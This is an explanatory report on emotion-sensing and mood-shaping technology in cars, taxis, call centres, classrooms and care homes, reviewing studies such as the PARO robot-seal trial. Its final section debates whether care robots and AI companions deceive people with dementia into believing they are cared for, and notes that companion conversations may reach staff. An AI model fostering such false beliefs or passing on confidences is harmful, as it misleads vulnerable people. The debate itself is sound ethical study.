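A more pleasant mood does not reliably improve driving. The review by Braun and colleagues includes a simulator study in which happy music made 17 French drivers perform worse, while sad music was associated with calmer, better driving. In other simulator studies, angry drivers who chose their own music drove more aggressively than angry drivers without music, but reacted faster. The music did not significantly affect the mood they reported.

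In an experiment on real roads, which the review also covers, Johnson and McKnight warned 55 American drivers about congestion ahead to keep them from getting angry. Drivers prone to anger became less aggressive, but the others became more aggressive, perhaps because the warning gave them something to be annoyed about. A carmaker that looked only at the average result could miss that it was making some customers more dangerous.

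Two approaches look more promising. In a simulator study, 36 students reported less negative emotion and drove better when a voice gave more charitable explanations for frustrating traffic than when it made negative comments or said nothing. Cool air reduced fatigue and improved driving in studies with 67 people in total. Neither method requires the car to recognise anger, and a tired driver can turn on the cold air themselves.

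None of this research shows that a mood feature prevents crashes. Crashes are so rare that an experiment with a few dozen people could not detect a difference in how often they happen. Braun and colleagues also suspect that null results often go unpublished. More than 40% of the experiments they analysed used students or company employees as participants.

Published accounts of the main experiments also don't mention anyone using these systems for weeks. Hassib's session took about an hour, and the light was on for a few minutes. The only hint about repeated exposure comes from an older on-road study of 22 Israeli students, whose response to calming music weakened slightly over the course of the study. Commuters might get used to a soothing cabin within a month, and the operator would then have to abandon it or make its effects stronger.

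The experiments also do not show what happens when someone switches the system off, asks for a different mood, or is told that they may do neither. The volunteers agreed to take part and could go home afterwards, so even their high ratings are little evidence of how a rider who must take the same bus every morning would feel.

### Drivers and passengers

The best reason to intervene in a driver's mood is that other people may get hurt. The review finds convincing evidence that anger leads to aggressive driving, slower reactions and poorer judgment of risk. *Evaluating Emotion Regulation Techniques for Supporting Driving Safety and Performance* puts the risk of driving with elevated emotions at ten times that of driving in a calmer state. Some of that difference may come from the dangerous traffic that upset the drivers, but even a much smaller difference would matter to other people on the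 road.

Partial automation does not remove this reason, because drivers still have to take over when the software cannot cope. *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* examines how anger affects them when they do. Under the General Safety Regulation's definitions, the driver of an "automated vehicle" may still have to intervene, while a "fully automated vehicle" moves without any driver supervision.

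Safety justifies an intervention only to the extent that it improves driving. This supports warning a driver who has looked down for four seconds. The safety case for coloured light is much weaker, because it helped lane-keeping in at most one experiment and harmed it in another. Safety gives no support to making the driver think better of the car.

A passenger's bad mood does not normally endanger anyone. It can affect the driver, since drivers say that conversations with passengers cause both good and bad feelings, and a fight on the shuttle would be a hazard. But a rider who is silently furious about a delay does not affect the driving. The employer may want to cheer that rider up out of kindness or to avoid a complaint, but it cannot justify doing so on grounds of road safety.

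Passengers can use relaxation techniques that would be dangerous for a driver. The review also covers an on-road study of 15 people in the United States who wore a virtual-reality headset showing a calming underwater world that moved with the car. Their arousal fell. Passengers also keep control because they can take the headset off.

### Driverless taxis and shared cabins

A driverless taxi has no driver whose mood could cause a crash. If its operator dims the lights to calm a passenger, it is probably doing so for comfort, repeat business, good ratings or fewer complaints. Safety would be a reason only in unusual cases, such as when a panicking passenger tries to open the door in traffic. A company could prepare for those cases without adjusting everyone else's mood on every trip.

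Competition gives riders some protection, since someone who hates the music can book with another company next time. It protects them less where one company runs all the taxis in town, and it doesn't help during the current ride. An operator could also use the same system to calm riders during a detour caused by its own software, and would probably get a better rating as a result.

Choosing a target mood is harder when riders share a cabin. One rider may want to wake up before work while another wants to sleep after a night shift. If the software aims for the average of the two, it may suit neither. If it responds to whoever seems most upset, that person's facial expression determines the lighting for everyone.

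The light may also expose tense passengers, because regular riders who learn that the cabin turns blue when somebody is tense will look round to see who it is. Hassib and colleagues saw a similar problem in cars and suggested showing the light only in front of the driver when there are passengers. They also pointed out that people can hide their feelings by keeping a neutral face but can hardly hide signals from the body. A bus that used heart-rate sensors would therefore take away the privacy that a neutral face gives.

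Giving each rider a small light and a headrest speaker with an off switch would solve part of this problem. European law already lets drivers turn off the distraction warning, even though that warning protects other people. The General Safety Regulation has no similar provision for passengers who don't want the lights to change.

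## How workplaces and classrooms manage feelings

Employers and schools have more power over people's feelings than a taxi company that dims the lights to calm a passenger, because they also pay, grade, promote or discipline the people whose feelings they want to change. Call centre managers who want staff to sound warm can discipline someone who sounds flat, or decline to promote them. Pupils are in a similar position when their teacher receives a score for how attentive they are, and the law requires them to attend school.

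This power affects how people behave in front of the sensors. Workers whose appraisal includes an emotion score have much more reason to smile at a camera than a taxi passenger does, so the software may end up measuring how well they fake emotions.

It also matters whether a tool changes the cause of a feeling or only the feeling. An employer can respond to a tense shift by hiring another worker, which removes a cause of the tension, or by playing slow music, which leaves the workload unchanged.

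### Music for the production line

Employers tried to manage workers' feelings with music decades before they had emotion recognition. The American company Muzak, which took that name in 1934, piped background music into factories and offices. From the 1940s it developed a method called Stimulus Progression. Muzak's staff rated recordings by how stimulating they were and arranged them in quarter-hour blocks, each of which grew livelier, with silence between blocks. The liveliest music came in mid-morning and mid-afternoon, when the company expected workers to tire.

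Muzak was meant to make factory workers alert, but it was played without measuring how alert any of them were. Everyone on the factory floor heard the same tune at the same time, including people who were already wide awake.

The company advertised gains in output. Richard Uhrbrock's 1961 review, *Music on the Job*, concluded that such unqualified claims were unproven. In some studies, young, inexperienced workers doing simple, repetitive tasks produced more with music, but experienced workers doing complex tasks did not. Most factory workers liked having music, but between 1% and 10% found it annoying and could not easily get away from it.

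*Effects of Music on Employee Attitude and Productivity in a Skateboard Factory* (Newman, Hunt and Rhodes, 1966) reports a small five-week test that compared four kinds of music with no music. The workers liked the music and believed they were getting more done, but output did not change. A manager who relied only on the workers' opinions would have wrongly concluded that the music raised output.

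More pleasant working hours are worth something even if output stays flat, but Muzak did nothing about the monotony that made workers tire. It had one advantage over later systems in that it kept no record of which workers' moods didn't improve.

### Emotional labour

In many service jobs, a worker's manner is part of what the employer sells. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild gave the name "emotional labour" to producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. She studied flight attendants, whose airline wanted them to be warm, and bill collectors, whose employers wanted them to be hard.

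Hochschild described two ways of managing feelings. In surface acting, people put on an expression they do not feel, like a flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger while seething. In deep acting, they try to bring on the feeling itself. The flight attendant might imagine that the passenger is afraid of flying, and so become less angry.

Surface acting seems to be harder on people than deep acting. Hülsheger and Schewe (2011) combined 95 studies in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor*. Surface acting correlated with signs of poor well-being, such as exhaustion, at 0.39 to 0.48, while deep acting correlated with them only weakly. These correlations don't show which causes which, and exhausted workers may fake more because they have little real warmth left. Even so, the findings are a reason to be wary of any tool that rewards workers for how they sound.

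### Coaching a call-centre agent's voice

Customer service agents at the insurer MetLife have their manner assessed during calls. The New York Times described the display in the corner of one agent's screen. A speedometer appeared if the agent, Conor Sprouls, talked too fast. A coffee cup meant he sounded sleepy, and a heart meant he should show more empathy.

Several companies sell tools of this kind. In a 2023 study of call-centre software, Christl describes a tool from Cogito that analyses both voices on a call. If the software detects a negative emotion in the customer, it suggests that the agent show empathy. It can also tell agents to respond faster or speak with more energy, and it shows supervisors what it has detected across a team. Software from a rival, CallMiner, gives each agent a quality score and sends similar prompts. In 2018 a manager at a call centre that used it estimated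 that agents saw three to five notifications a minute during a typical call.

These tools are designed to shape the emotions of the worker and the customer at once. The company mainly wants to change how the customer feels, and it uses the worker's voice to do so, which makes the worker part of the closed loop.

Some agents found the judgments absurd. Christl relays the journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with people at an insurance call centre that used Cogito. One agent laughed with joy over the birth of a child, which set off the empathy alarm and led a supervisor to review the call. Another claimed that agents could meet their empathy targets by saying "sorry" a lot, even when it was inappropriate. An agent who worked with software from another company, Voci, repeatedly lost marks for negative emotion, although managers had praised her empathetic manner.

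The same insurance call centre agents said they spent ten hours a day taking calls from people facing terminal illness, miscarriage or the death of a relative. They had 12 minutes per call, one minute to fill out the insurance form, and 30 minutes a month for bathroom breaks and personal time. They reported chronic anxiety and insomnia. A heart icon changes none of these conditions, and Christl calls the software a "cheap and poor substitute" for improving them.

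Christl also cautions that it is unclear how employers configure and use these products. A supervisor could treat the prompts as private advice and never look at the scores. The interviews were with a few unhappy agents, so they show how badly such a tool can go wrong but not how often.

### Softening the caller's voice

SoftVoice, a service that the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank began selling on 2 February 2026, changes the customer's voice instead of the worker's. According to SoftBank (2026), it analyses features of the caller's speech, such as pitch and intensity, and makes an aggressive tone calmer before the operator hears it, without changing the words. The idea came from an in-house programme for new business ventures (SoftBank, 2024).

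Since October 2026, Japanese law has required employers to take measures against abuse by customers. SoftBank trained its call-centre software on 60,000 hours of recorded voices, including shouting, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026).

The evidence that the voice processing helps comes from SoftBank's own tests. The company reports that processed calls scored more than 30% lower on an index of perceived anger than unprocessed ones, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling times. Asia News Network reports instead that the trials cut employees' mental burdens by over 30%. These are different measures, since making callers sound less angry may not reduce operators' fatigue by the same amount. The anger index also doesn't measure whether fewer operators fall ill or resign.

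Still, SoftVoice has two advantages over the heart icon. It addresses one of the things that upset the operator, the shouting, without requiring the operator to feel or display anything. It also does not need to measure the operator's emotions, so it produces no score for a manager to read.

Softening callers' voices leaves other causes of distress in place, such as insults. The operator also loses some information, since tone can show that a caller is frightened or that a complaint is serious. SoftBank's software can also help operators by playing automated warnings to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. But if customers shout because the company keeps losing their refunds, the best remedy is to fix the refunds, and managers who never hear the shouting may feel less pressure to do so.

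### What monitored workers describe

The most detailed account of how workers experience monitoring comes from Nazanin Andalibi's research group at the University of Michigan. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their feelings or other inner states. The other nine knew of no such software at work, so the researchers asked them to imagine that their existing monitoring, such as security cameras, could also infer emotions.

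The researchers tried not to lead people towards complaints. They recruited people who knew about workplace monitoring in general, not emotion monitoring in particular. They also left questions about privacy until the end and skipped them if the person had already raised the subject.

Privacy came up anyway, and was the main theme. People accepted that an employer might care how they behaved towards customers, but thought that what they felt was none of its business. Several compared records of their emotions to medical records. One social worker did not mind staff surveys, because she could choose what to answer, but objected to software that worked out her feelings from her writing or her body. Another worker did not want her employer to know even that she was happy.

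Workers who knew about the monitoring described masking their feelings. At one call centre, software prompted agents to smile more when it rated them "not perky enough". Workers also hid their feelings to protect themselves, because a blank or cheerful manner revealed less to the employer. Roemmich and colleagues therefore see emotional labour as a way both to satisfy the employer and to keep feelings private. The software makes both harder, because workers have to act more and it is said to detect the feelings they are hiding.

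The acting took effort. The agent who received the whispered prompts said that the monitoring "drains the snot out of" her. A man whose call centre analysed staff webcam recordings described worrying constantly and using up energy that he could have put into the job.

At the same call centre, a colleague's performance review drew on emotion tracking and other data that suggested he was dissatisfied with his job, and managers began to doubt whether he could do it. A healthcare aide described a colleague who felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain her mood after the software read it as negative. Her employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

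Monitoring also seems to have weakened what Hirschman called voice, meaning complaints by people who stay. Staff at the webcam-monitored call centre complained to one another about the cameras, but only face to face, to avoid leaving the employer a digital record. Their immediate boss sometimes overheard and stayed neutral. The employer had asked them to sign a consent form, and they believed they would lose their jobs if they refused, so a signature may not show that they consented freely.

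Roemmich and colleagues interviewed only fifteen people, which is too few to show how common any of this is, and they do not claim to show it. The six who knew about the monitoring mostly worked with the public, in jobs that already demanded a pleasant manner. The other nine were predicting how they would react, although both groups raised similar themes. A human supervisor listening in on calls can also cause strain, and the study had no comparison group to show whether this monitoring causes more.

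### Larger studies by the same group

In a later survey, Andalibi's group asked 395 American adults to describe in their own words the benefits and risks of emotion monitoring at work. According to The Conversation, 289 of them were chosen to represent the population, and the other 106 came from groups the technology might harm more, including people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with mental illness. Of respondents, 32% saw no benefit to themselves.

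Many others saw some benefit but had serious reservations, which Andalibi summarises in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025). Companies say the software improves performance and well-being, but respondents expected to perform worse because they would be anxious and would spend effort acting in ways the system would read favourably. They also expected this acting to wear them down.

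The survey asked about hypothetical monitoring, and people often get used to technologies they dislike in theory. But the workers in the earlier interviews who had been monitored reported the same two problems.

The University of Michigan School of Information reports that, in another study from the group, people of colour were generally more comfortable with emotion AI than white people were, except in some settings such as public spaces and job interviews.

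Errors can still affect some groups more than others. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports a test in which Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition services. Face++ labelled Black players angry twice as often as white players. When expressions were ambiguous, Microsoft's service labelled Black players contemptuous three times as often as white players. Newer systems may do better, but a similar bias in a workplace tool would make some people work harder than their colleagues to look calm.

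Andalibi's broader objection is that emotion AI treats poor well-being as something to detect and manage in the worker, when it is often caused by how the employer organises the work. This criticism applies even to an accurate system, because knowing that a team is exhausted helps only if the manager is willing to change the rota.

### What employers use and what companies patent

In 2026, Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in restaurant workers' headsets that tracks whether they say "please" and "thank you" and warns them when a soda fountain is running low (KESQ, *Your boss is watching you*, 2026). The Decoder described the chatbot as a pilot that evaluates workers' interactions for friendliness. By late November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* that the company was using Patty to monitor drive-through staff.

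Counting polite words is far easier than recognising an emotion, and it avoids most of the scientific doubts about reading faces. It still enforces emotional labour, though a cashier who says "thank you" in a hostile tone can pass, which may be a small relief to the cashier.

Employers may monitor office workers' moods through their messages and meetings. Tech Brew lists Aware, which checks employees' Slack messages for "sentiment and toxicity", and MorphCast, which analyses faces in video meetings. These tools only measure feelings until a manager acts on the results or staff know about the tools and adjust.

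Patents suggest what companies have considered, but most never become products. The Irish Times (2026) mentions patent filings by Microsoft for recording expressions and body language in meetings, by Amazon for tracking emotion in voices, and by Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. There were also reports in August 2026 that Meta had patented a wearable device that would analyse the wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings. The office company WeWork once built a prototype that tracked moods from faces, but it gave high scores to uncomfortable smiles, and the plan did not go ahead.

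The number of workers subject to emotion monitoring is hard to estimate. The consulting firm Gartner estimates that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor employees in some form, but that figure includes keystroke logging and location tracking. Employers do not always have to tell staff about monitoring, so surveys of workers would miss some cases. The EU forbids most emotion inference at work and in education. The United States has no equivalent national ban, although California's legislature passed a bill against the practice in August 2026, according to HR Brew.

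### The case for monitoring at work

Defenders argue that employers cannot fix distress they do not know about. In *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, Dunham (2026) reports that some companies now sell tools they say can spot bullying managers before anyone complains to the personnel department. Here the boss is under suspicion, whereas workplace surveillance usually targets workers. The tools could help workers who are too frightened to complain, and if the employer then removes the bully, it has dealt with the cause of their distress.

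Software that searches everyone's messages for signs of bullying will also scan workers' complaints about their managers. The experts Dunham consulted warn of such trade-offs between protection and monitoring. A worker might reasonably want the tool if an outside body received the alerts, but dread it if they went to the boss's friends.

Monitoring the mood of a whole team is less intrusive than scoring each person, and probably more accurate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose review found that faces are weak evidence of emotion, told Scientific American that readings become more meaningful when they combine many people's reactions, because individual errors matter less. But Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, points out that sentiment analysis can detect a fall in a team's mood without identifying the reason. The employer still has to ask people what is wrong. If staff trust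 the employer enough to answer, a regular survey might have been enough, and the employer would not have needed to monitor their messages.

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a worker who supervised a factory floor with dangerous machinery and thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents. As with drivers, this safety argument supports measuring tiredness and offering a break, but not requiring a tired person to look cheerful.

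The information scientist Jeffrey Stanton told The Irish Times that workers would resist less if employers involved them in the decision. He also said that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if nobody used them for "negative feedback". That condition is hard to guarantee, because a manager who has seen a poor score cannot easily forget it when choosing whom to promote.

### Tutors that respond to boredom and confusion

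Schools have a better reason than most operators to care about feelings, because pupils who are bored or hopelessly lost learn little. A good human tutor notices this and changes the explanation. Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser spent much of the 2000s and early 2010s trying to make software do the same.

The researchers used AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as physics by conversation. The program asks a question, compares the student's typed answer with a good one, and gives hints until the student has covered the missing points.

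A 2010 study suggests that contentment is a poor goal for a classroom. In *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, Baker, D'Mello, Rodrigo and Graesser examined students using three learning programs. Boredom was the most persistent of the unpleasant states. It was associated with poorer learning and with "gaming the system", such as clicking through hints to reach the answer. Frustration was less persistent and less closely tied to poor learning.

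D'Mello and Graesser then built a version of AutoTutor that estimated boredom, confusion and frustration from students' faces, posture and conversation. When it detected one of these, an animated tutor responded with sympathy and encouragement, for instance by saying that the material was difficult. *AutoTutor and Affective AutoTutor* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2012) reports that students who knew little about the subject learned more from the supportive version than from the ordinary one, but only in the second of two sessions. Students who already knew a lot never benefited.

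The finding fits common sense, since a struggling student may need reassurance and a capable one may just want the next problem. It also shows the limits of addressing only the feeling. Sympathy may persuade a confused student to keep trying, but the student still needs a better explanation to clear up the confusion.

The group also made students feel worse on purpose to help them learn. In *Confusion Can Be Beneficial for Learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman, Pekrun and Graesser had students discuss flawed scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some discussions the characters contradicted each other or both gave a wrong opinion, and then asked the human student who was right.

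Students did substantially better on later tests, including tests that applied the ideas to new cases, but only when the contradictions had confused them. The researchers inferred confusion mainly from how students answered right after a contradiction, because students' own reports of confusion hardly changed.

The experimenters could randomly assign students to receive contradictions, but they could not control who became confused. Perhaps the students who became confused were the ones paying attention, and would have learned more anyway. The theory also holds that confusion helps only if students resolve it, so the experiment does not justify leaving them confused at the end of a lesson.

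Software can also reduce boredom without detecting it. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in a class that used discussion and group work. Students learned more with the tutor, in less time, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated. The tutor answered questions at once and let students go at their own pace, which addresses two common causes of boredom. The trial covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, so its results may not predict how a class of 12-year-olds would react after a term with such a tutor.

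### Headbands and cameras in class

Schools have also bought tools that only monitor attention and do not teach. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* filmed a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, where pupils wore headbands from the company BrainCo that recorded electrical activity at the scalp. A light on the front showed red when the software classified a child as concentrating and blue when it classified the child as distracted. Teachers and parents could see the scores, and one boy said his parents punished him for low ones.

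Movement disturbs this kind of recording, and children move a lot. Even a perfectly accurate headband would have shown a teacher only which pupils were distracted, not whether the cause was a dull lesson or a poor night's sleep. The light also showed each child's lapse to the whole room. After the report spread and people objected online, the local education authorities had the school stop using the headbands.

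In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou installed cameras that scanned the class every 30 seconds and sorted pupils' expressions into categories such as happy, angry and surprised. One pupil told reporters that they felt watched all the time and no longer dared to let their mind wander. In 2019 China's Ministry of Education said it would curb the use of facial recognition in schools.

The school could say the cameras worked if its aim was to make pupils look attentive. Looking attentive is a pupil's version of surface acting, and a child who is concentrating on their face has less attention left for the lesson.

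Teachers can also be unable to avoid these cameras. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a teacher who worked remotely while software analysed her face and voice as part of her performance record. She disagreed with the automated lesson plans and learned to lower her voice and control her expression so that the software would not reveal it. This made her employer less likely to hear about any problems with the plans. The employer told her that she was not expressing herself "the right way" and warned that it might not rehire her.

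Supporters of classroom monitoring say it brings help to pupils who would never raise a hand. CNN's *This AI reads children's emotions as they learn* (2021) describes 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong program that read pupils' faces through their webcams during remote lessons. Its founder, Viola Lam, a former teacher, had found it hard to tell which pupils were struggling. The number of schools using it grew from 34 to 83 in a year. The company said pupils who used it did 10% better in exams, but pupils in schools that buy new software may differ from other pupils in many ways.

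Better evidence for earlier help comes from a system that does not need to read faces. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2018) gave teachers glasses that displayed symbols above pupils' heads while the class worked on maths software. Only the teacher could see the symbols, which showed, for example, who had stopped working, who was clicking through hints, and who kept making mistakes despite getting help. In an experiment with 286 pupils in 18 classrooms, reported in *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool*, pupils learned more when their teachers had this information. The glasses drew teachers towards the pupils who were furthest behind.

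## How care settings calm and comfort people with machines

Unlike a pupil who hates wearing a headband, a care-home resident with dementia may be unable to complain about a device or go home in the afternoon. A resident who understands at breakfast that a machine is meant to soothe them may forget by lunch, so explaining it once does little good. A relative often has to consent on the resident's behalf.

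A care home has a better reason to change people's feelings than a carmaker or an employer does, because relieving distress is part of its job. A resident might be terrified every evening because she cannot find her mother, who died decades ago. Staff who left her frightened out of respect for her independence would be neglecting her.

But distress can also communicate a need. *Appendix PP State Operations Manual F605* (2025), federal guidance for inspectors of American nursing homes, describes crying, pacing, cursing and hitting as attempts to communicate needs or discomfort that a person may be unable to put into words. For someone who has lost most of their speech, agitation may be the only form left of what Hirschman called voice. A machine that stops a resident's pacing may have comforted her, or it may have hidden a sign that she is in pain.

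### Robot pets, talking companions and soothing rooms

The best-studied device is PARO, a robot baby seal from Japan that weighs about as much as a newborn child. It has five sensors and responds to the user and the surroundings by moving its tail and flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making seal noises. PARO is an emotion-shaping system because it is meant to comfort people, but it does not need to estimate how they feel. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises it as a medical device, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. Robot pets also give residents a substitute for live animals, which most Australian care homes do not let them keep, according to *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*.

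Conversational companions are newer. Some talk to people by telephone, some appear as faces on a screen, and a few are robots. Abi, a humanoid robot already used in Australian care homes, can speak up to 90 languages, recognise people over time, sing and play simple games, according to UC Davis (2026).

A care home could also use the shuttle's closed loop in its lounge, with a microphone or wristband detecting signs of agitation and software slowing the music or softening the light in response. Residents can push a robot seal away or hang up on a telephone companion, but they cannot escape the ceiling light any more than the shuttle's riders can. Trials of robot pets are also weak evidence for rooms that adapt in this way, because holding something furry is very different from sitting under a dimmed lamp.

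### The Australian trial of PARO

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland. More than half lived in secure dementia units. The researchers randomised whole homes, not individuals, because residents of the same home might otherwise have come across one another's robots.

Nine homes received PARO, nine continued with usual care, and the other ten received a PARO with its robotic features disabled. Comparing the homes with working and disabled PAROs separates the effect of the robot's behaviour from the effect of having something soft to hold.

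Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave residents the robot or the toy with a scripted introduction, left, and came back 15 minutes later to collect it. In earlier studies a person had led the sessions, so nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from that person's company. The researchers filmed residents before and during some of the sessions and measured how long they showed pleasure, anger, agitation and so on. Care staff also rated how often each resident was agitated over the previous two weeks.

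The table lists effect sizes (Cohen's d), which measure the difference between two groups relative to how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.2 is small, and the researchers counted 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome over ten weeks | PARO against disabled PARO | PARO against usual care | Disabled PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the object | 0.61 more | not compared | not compared |
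| Positive talk during the session | 0.29 more | not compared | not compared |
| Pleasure | no clear difference | 0.20 more | no clear difference |
| Neutral mood | no clear difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on video | no clear difference | 0.12 less | no clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The working robot held people's attention better than the toy, but the trial found no clear difference between the two in pleasure or agitation. They may still differ, since only the working robot clearly did better than usual care on those measures. Any advantage was small, though, and Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may serve well where money is short.

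PARO's effect on pleasure, compared with usual care, also faded. It was 0.78 in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth, and there was no sign of it five weeks after the sessions ended.

The two measures of agitation gave different results, perhaps because they covered different periods. The video measure compared the 15 minutes before a session with the 15 minutes during it, while the staff ratings covered two weeks. PARO may have calmed people only while they held it. But many staff left the rating form blank or unfinished, which could have hidden a real improvement.

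Residents' anger rose more with PARO than with usual care in the first and fifth weeks, with effects of 0.20 and 0.26. The researchers reviewed the videos and found that a small group accounted for much of this anger, and that it was not directed at the robot itself. Residents were angry because PARO had interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because the assistant had taken it away. Software that registered only "anger" would not have recorded these reasonable grievances.

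The researchers had written consent from each resident, or from the next of kin if the resident could not give it. They also asked residents for spoken assent at every session, so a person who had forgotten the study could still refuse the seal. A lighting system would not provide that protection unless someone designed it in.

### Later reviews

Later reviews have not found a much larger effect. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, pooled four PARO studies with 484 people and found an effect on agitation of 0.32. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with no effect. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises an earlier pooled analysis of 14 studies, which included other robots and lifelike dolls. Agitation, positive mood and social interaction improved, with effects between 0.38 and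 0.49, but depression, anxiety and quality of life did not.

Residents and families presumably care most about quality of life, and the evidence that robots improve it is mixed. Of seven robot studies in *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions*, two found a significant improvement, and one trial found a significant decline in the group that used PARO.

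PARO also seems to help less with more agitated residents, the people a busy home would most want to calm. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more from the robot. The researchers recommended reserving it for people with low to moderate agitation.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) concludes that PARO works when trained staff run structured sessions, and not when a home leaves it in a common room. That is sensible advice for a home that already owns one, but much of the benefit may come from the trained person who sits down with a resident three times a week. Moyle's team tried to find out whether it did by leaving residents alone with the robot. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support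 for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025), a registered trial, will compare an active companion robot with the same robot in a quiet mode and with no robot.

### Companions that hold a conversation

Evidence about conversational companions is much more limited. UNSW's *Why AI companionship may be part of the future of aged care* (2026) describes a pilot in which 12 residents of a Sydney care home talked to characters designed with the help of people living with dementia. Reported loneliness fell by 16% over five weeks. With so few people, attention from a research team could easily explain a change of that size. Suraj Samtani, the clinical psychologist who describes the pilot, calls for a larger randomised trial.

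One resident, whom Samtani calls Rose, often spoke about her traumatic childhood and the loss of her mother. She could repeat the story to the companion, Viv, as often as she liked, and sometimes talked to it for two hours, whereas aged care staff typically have about 30 minutes a day for each resident. Several others in the pilot made clear they preferred real people.

*Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025) tested a companion that talks to residents by telephone. The researchers approached 33 people, enrolled 28, and had complete results for 23 after four weeks. Those with more serious depression symptoms at the start improved by an average of 5.7 points on a 27-point questionnaire, according to LeadingAge's *AI companions are having a moment connection remains the strategy*. People who score badly on one day tend to score better later even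 without help, so a comparison group is essential for telling whether the companion caused the improvement, and the researchers ask for controlled studies. *NursingLLM*, a chatbot that answers health questions, left people feeling more supported in a preliminary study with 16 residents of two care centres.

What residents tell an AI companion may also reach staff. CBS News' *AI companion helps Bronx senior living facility residents combat loneliness* reports that nearly 70 residents of RiverSpring Living in the Bronx joined a pilot of a telephone companion called Meela, and that the medical director receives bullet points from the conversations. These could reveal an illness early, but they could also pass a resident's complaints about the night staff on to management.

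An operator in Oregon treated mood as a vital sign, like temperature. Provider Magazine's *Bringing AI and Person Centered Care Together in Emotional Vital Signs* describes a pilot in which 21 residents with dementia in secured communities had access to an AI companion for 29 days while staff scored their mood daily. The pilot had no comparison group, and the article reports individual averages of up to 2.5 on a scale from −2 to +2, which is impossible. Executives of the operator and the chief executive of a technology company wrote the article.

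The words staff used in their notes are more informative than the scores. In this largely positive record, staff described residents as "pleasant", "smiling", "redirectable" and "cooperative". The last two describe how easy someone is to look after. A resident who refuses a bath may be in good spirits and still score badly on such a measure.

Long studies are rare. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) describes five older people who used a talking robot for 18 months, but in their own homes and with no comparison group. UC Davis researchers are following up to 25 residents of a California memory-care unit for a year to see how residents, families and staff live with Abi. The lead investigator, Roschelle Fritz, says that short trials cannot show what happens once the novelty fades, a concern supported by how quickly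 the pleasure of PARO wore off.

### The dispute over deception

Human carers often mislead people with dementia. When a widow asks where her husband is, a nurse may say that he is at work. In *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) note that carers often need white lies and misdirection to do their jobs, and ask whether robots should use them too.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In the hands of machines* that using robots for companionship and emotional care is unethical. They reason that a robot cannot care about anyone, so people who feel cared for by one must be mistaken about what it is. They say this mistake harms people even if they enjoy it, because people want to be loved and not merely to believe that they are. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which most people would refuse to swap their lives for a perfect simulation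 of a better one. Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that anyone who sets out to create the illusion of being cared for is managing old people like objects, however kindly, and that everyone has a duty to see the world as it is.

The duty to see the world accurately is the weakest part of the argument, since people whose illness prevents them from doing so can hardly be blamed. Nozick's example is also a poor match for 15 minutes with a robot seal, because nobody has to give up their real life to enjoy that. It is closer to the case of a resident who spends hours each day with a companion and believes that it loves her.

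The claim that comfort depends on a mistake is partly empirical, and Moyle's trial casts some doubt on it. The disabled PARO did nothing, so it could not give anyone the illusion of a response, yet residents who held it spent less time in a neutral mood than those under usual care. Sparrow and Sparrow allow that people might enjoy a robot without being fooled, but they expect the enjoyment to be slight and short-lived, like the pleasure of an interesting view from a window. The decline in pleasure over ten weeks fits that prediction fairly well, though even a slight pleasure is worth having for someone who spends all day in one chair.

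In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) later put more weight on the parts of welfare other than feeling happy. This version of the argument is harder to answer, because a resident could be cheerful and still have no friends, no visitors and no say in her own life. It counts against care that provides only comfort, and much less against comfort added to good care.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) take a more moderate view in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*. They accept that robot pets can improve people's well-being, and they judge a deception by its effects. A resident might neglect her friends for the robot, worry about it, confide in it without knowing who will hear, or lose visits because her family thinks she has company.

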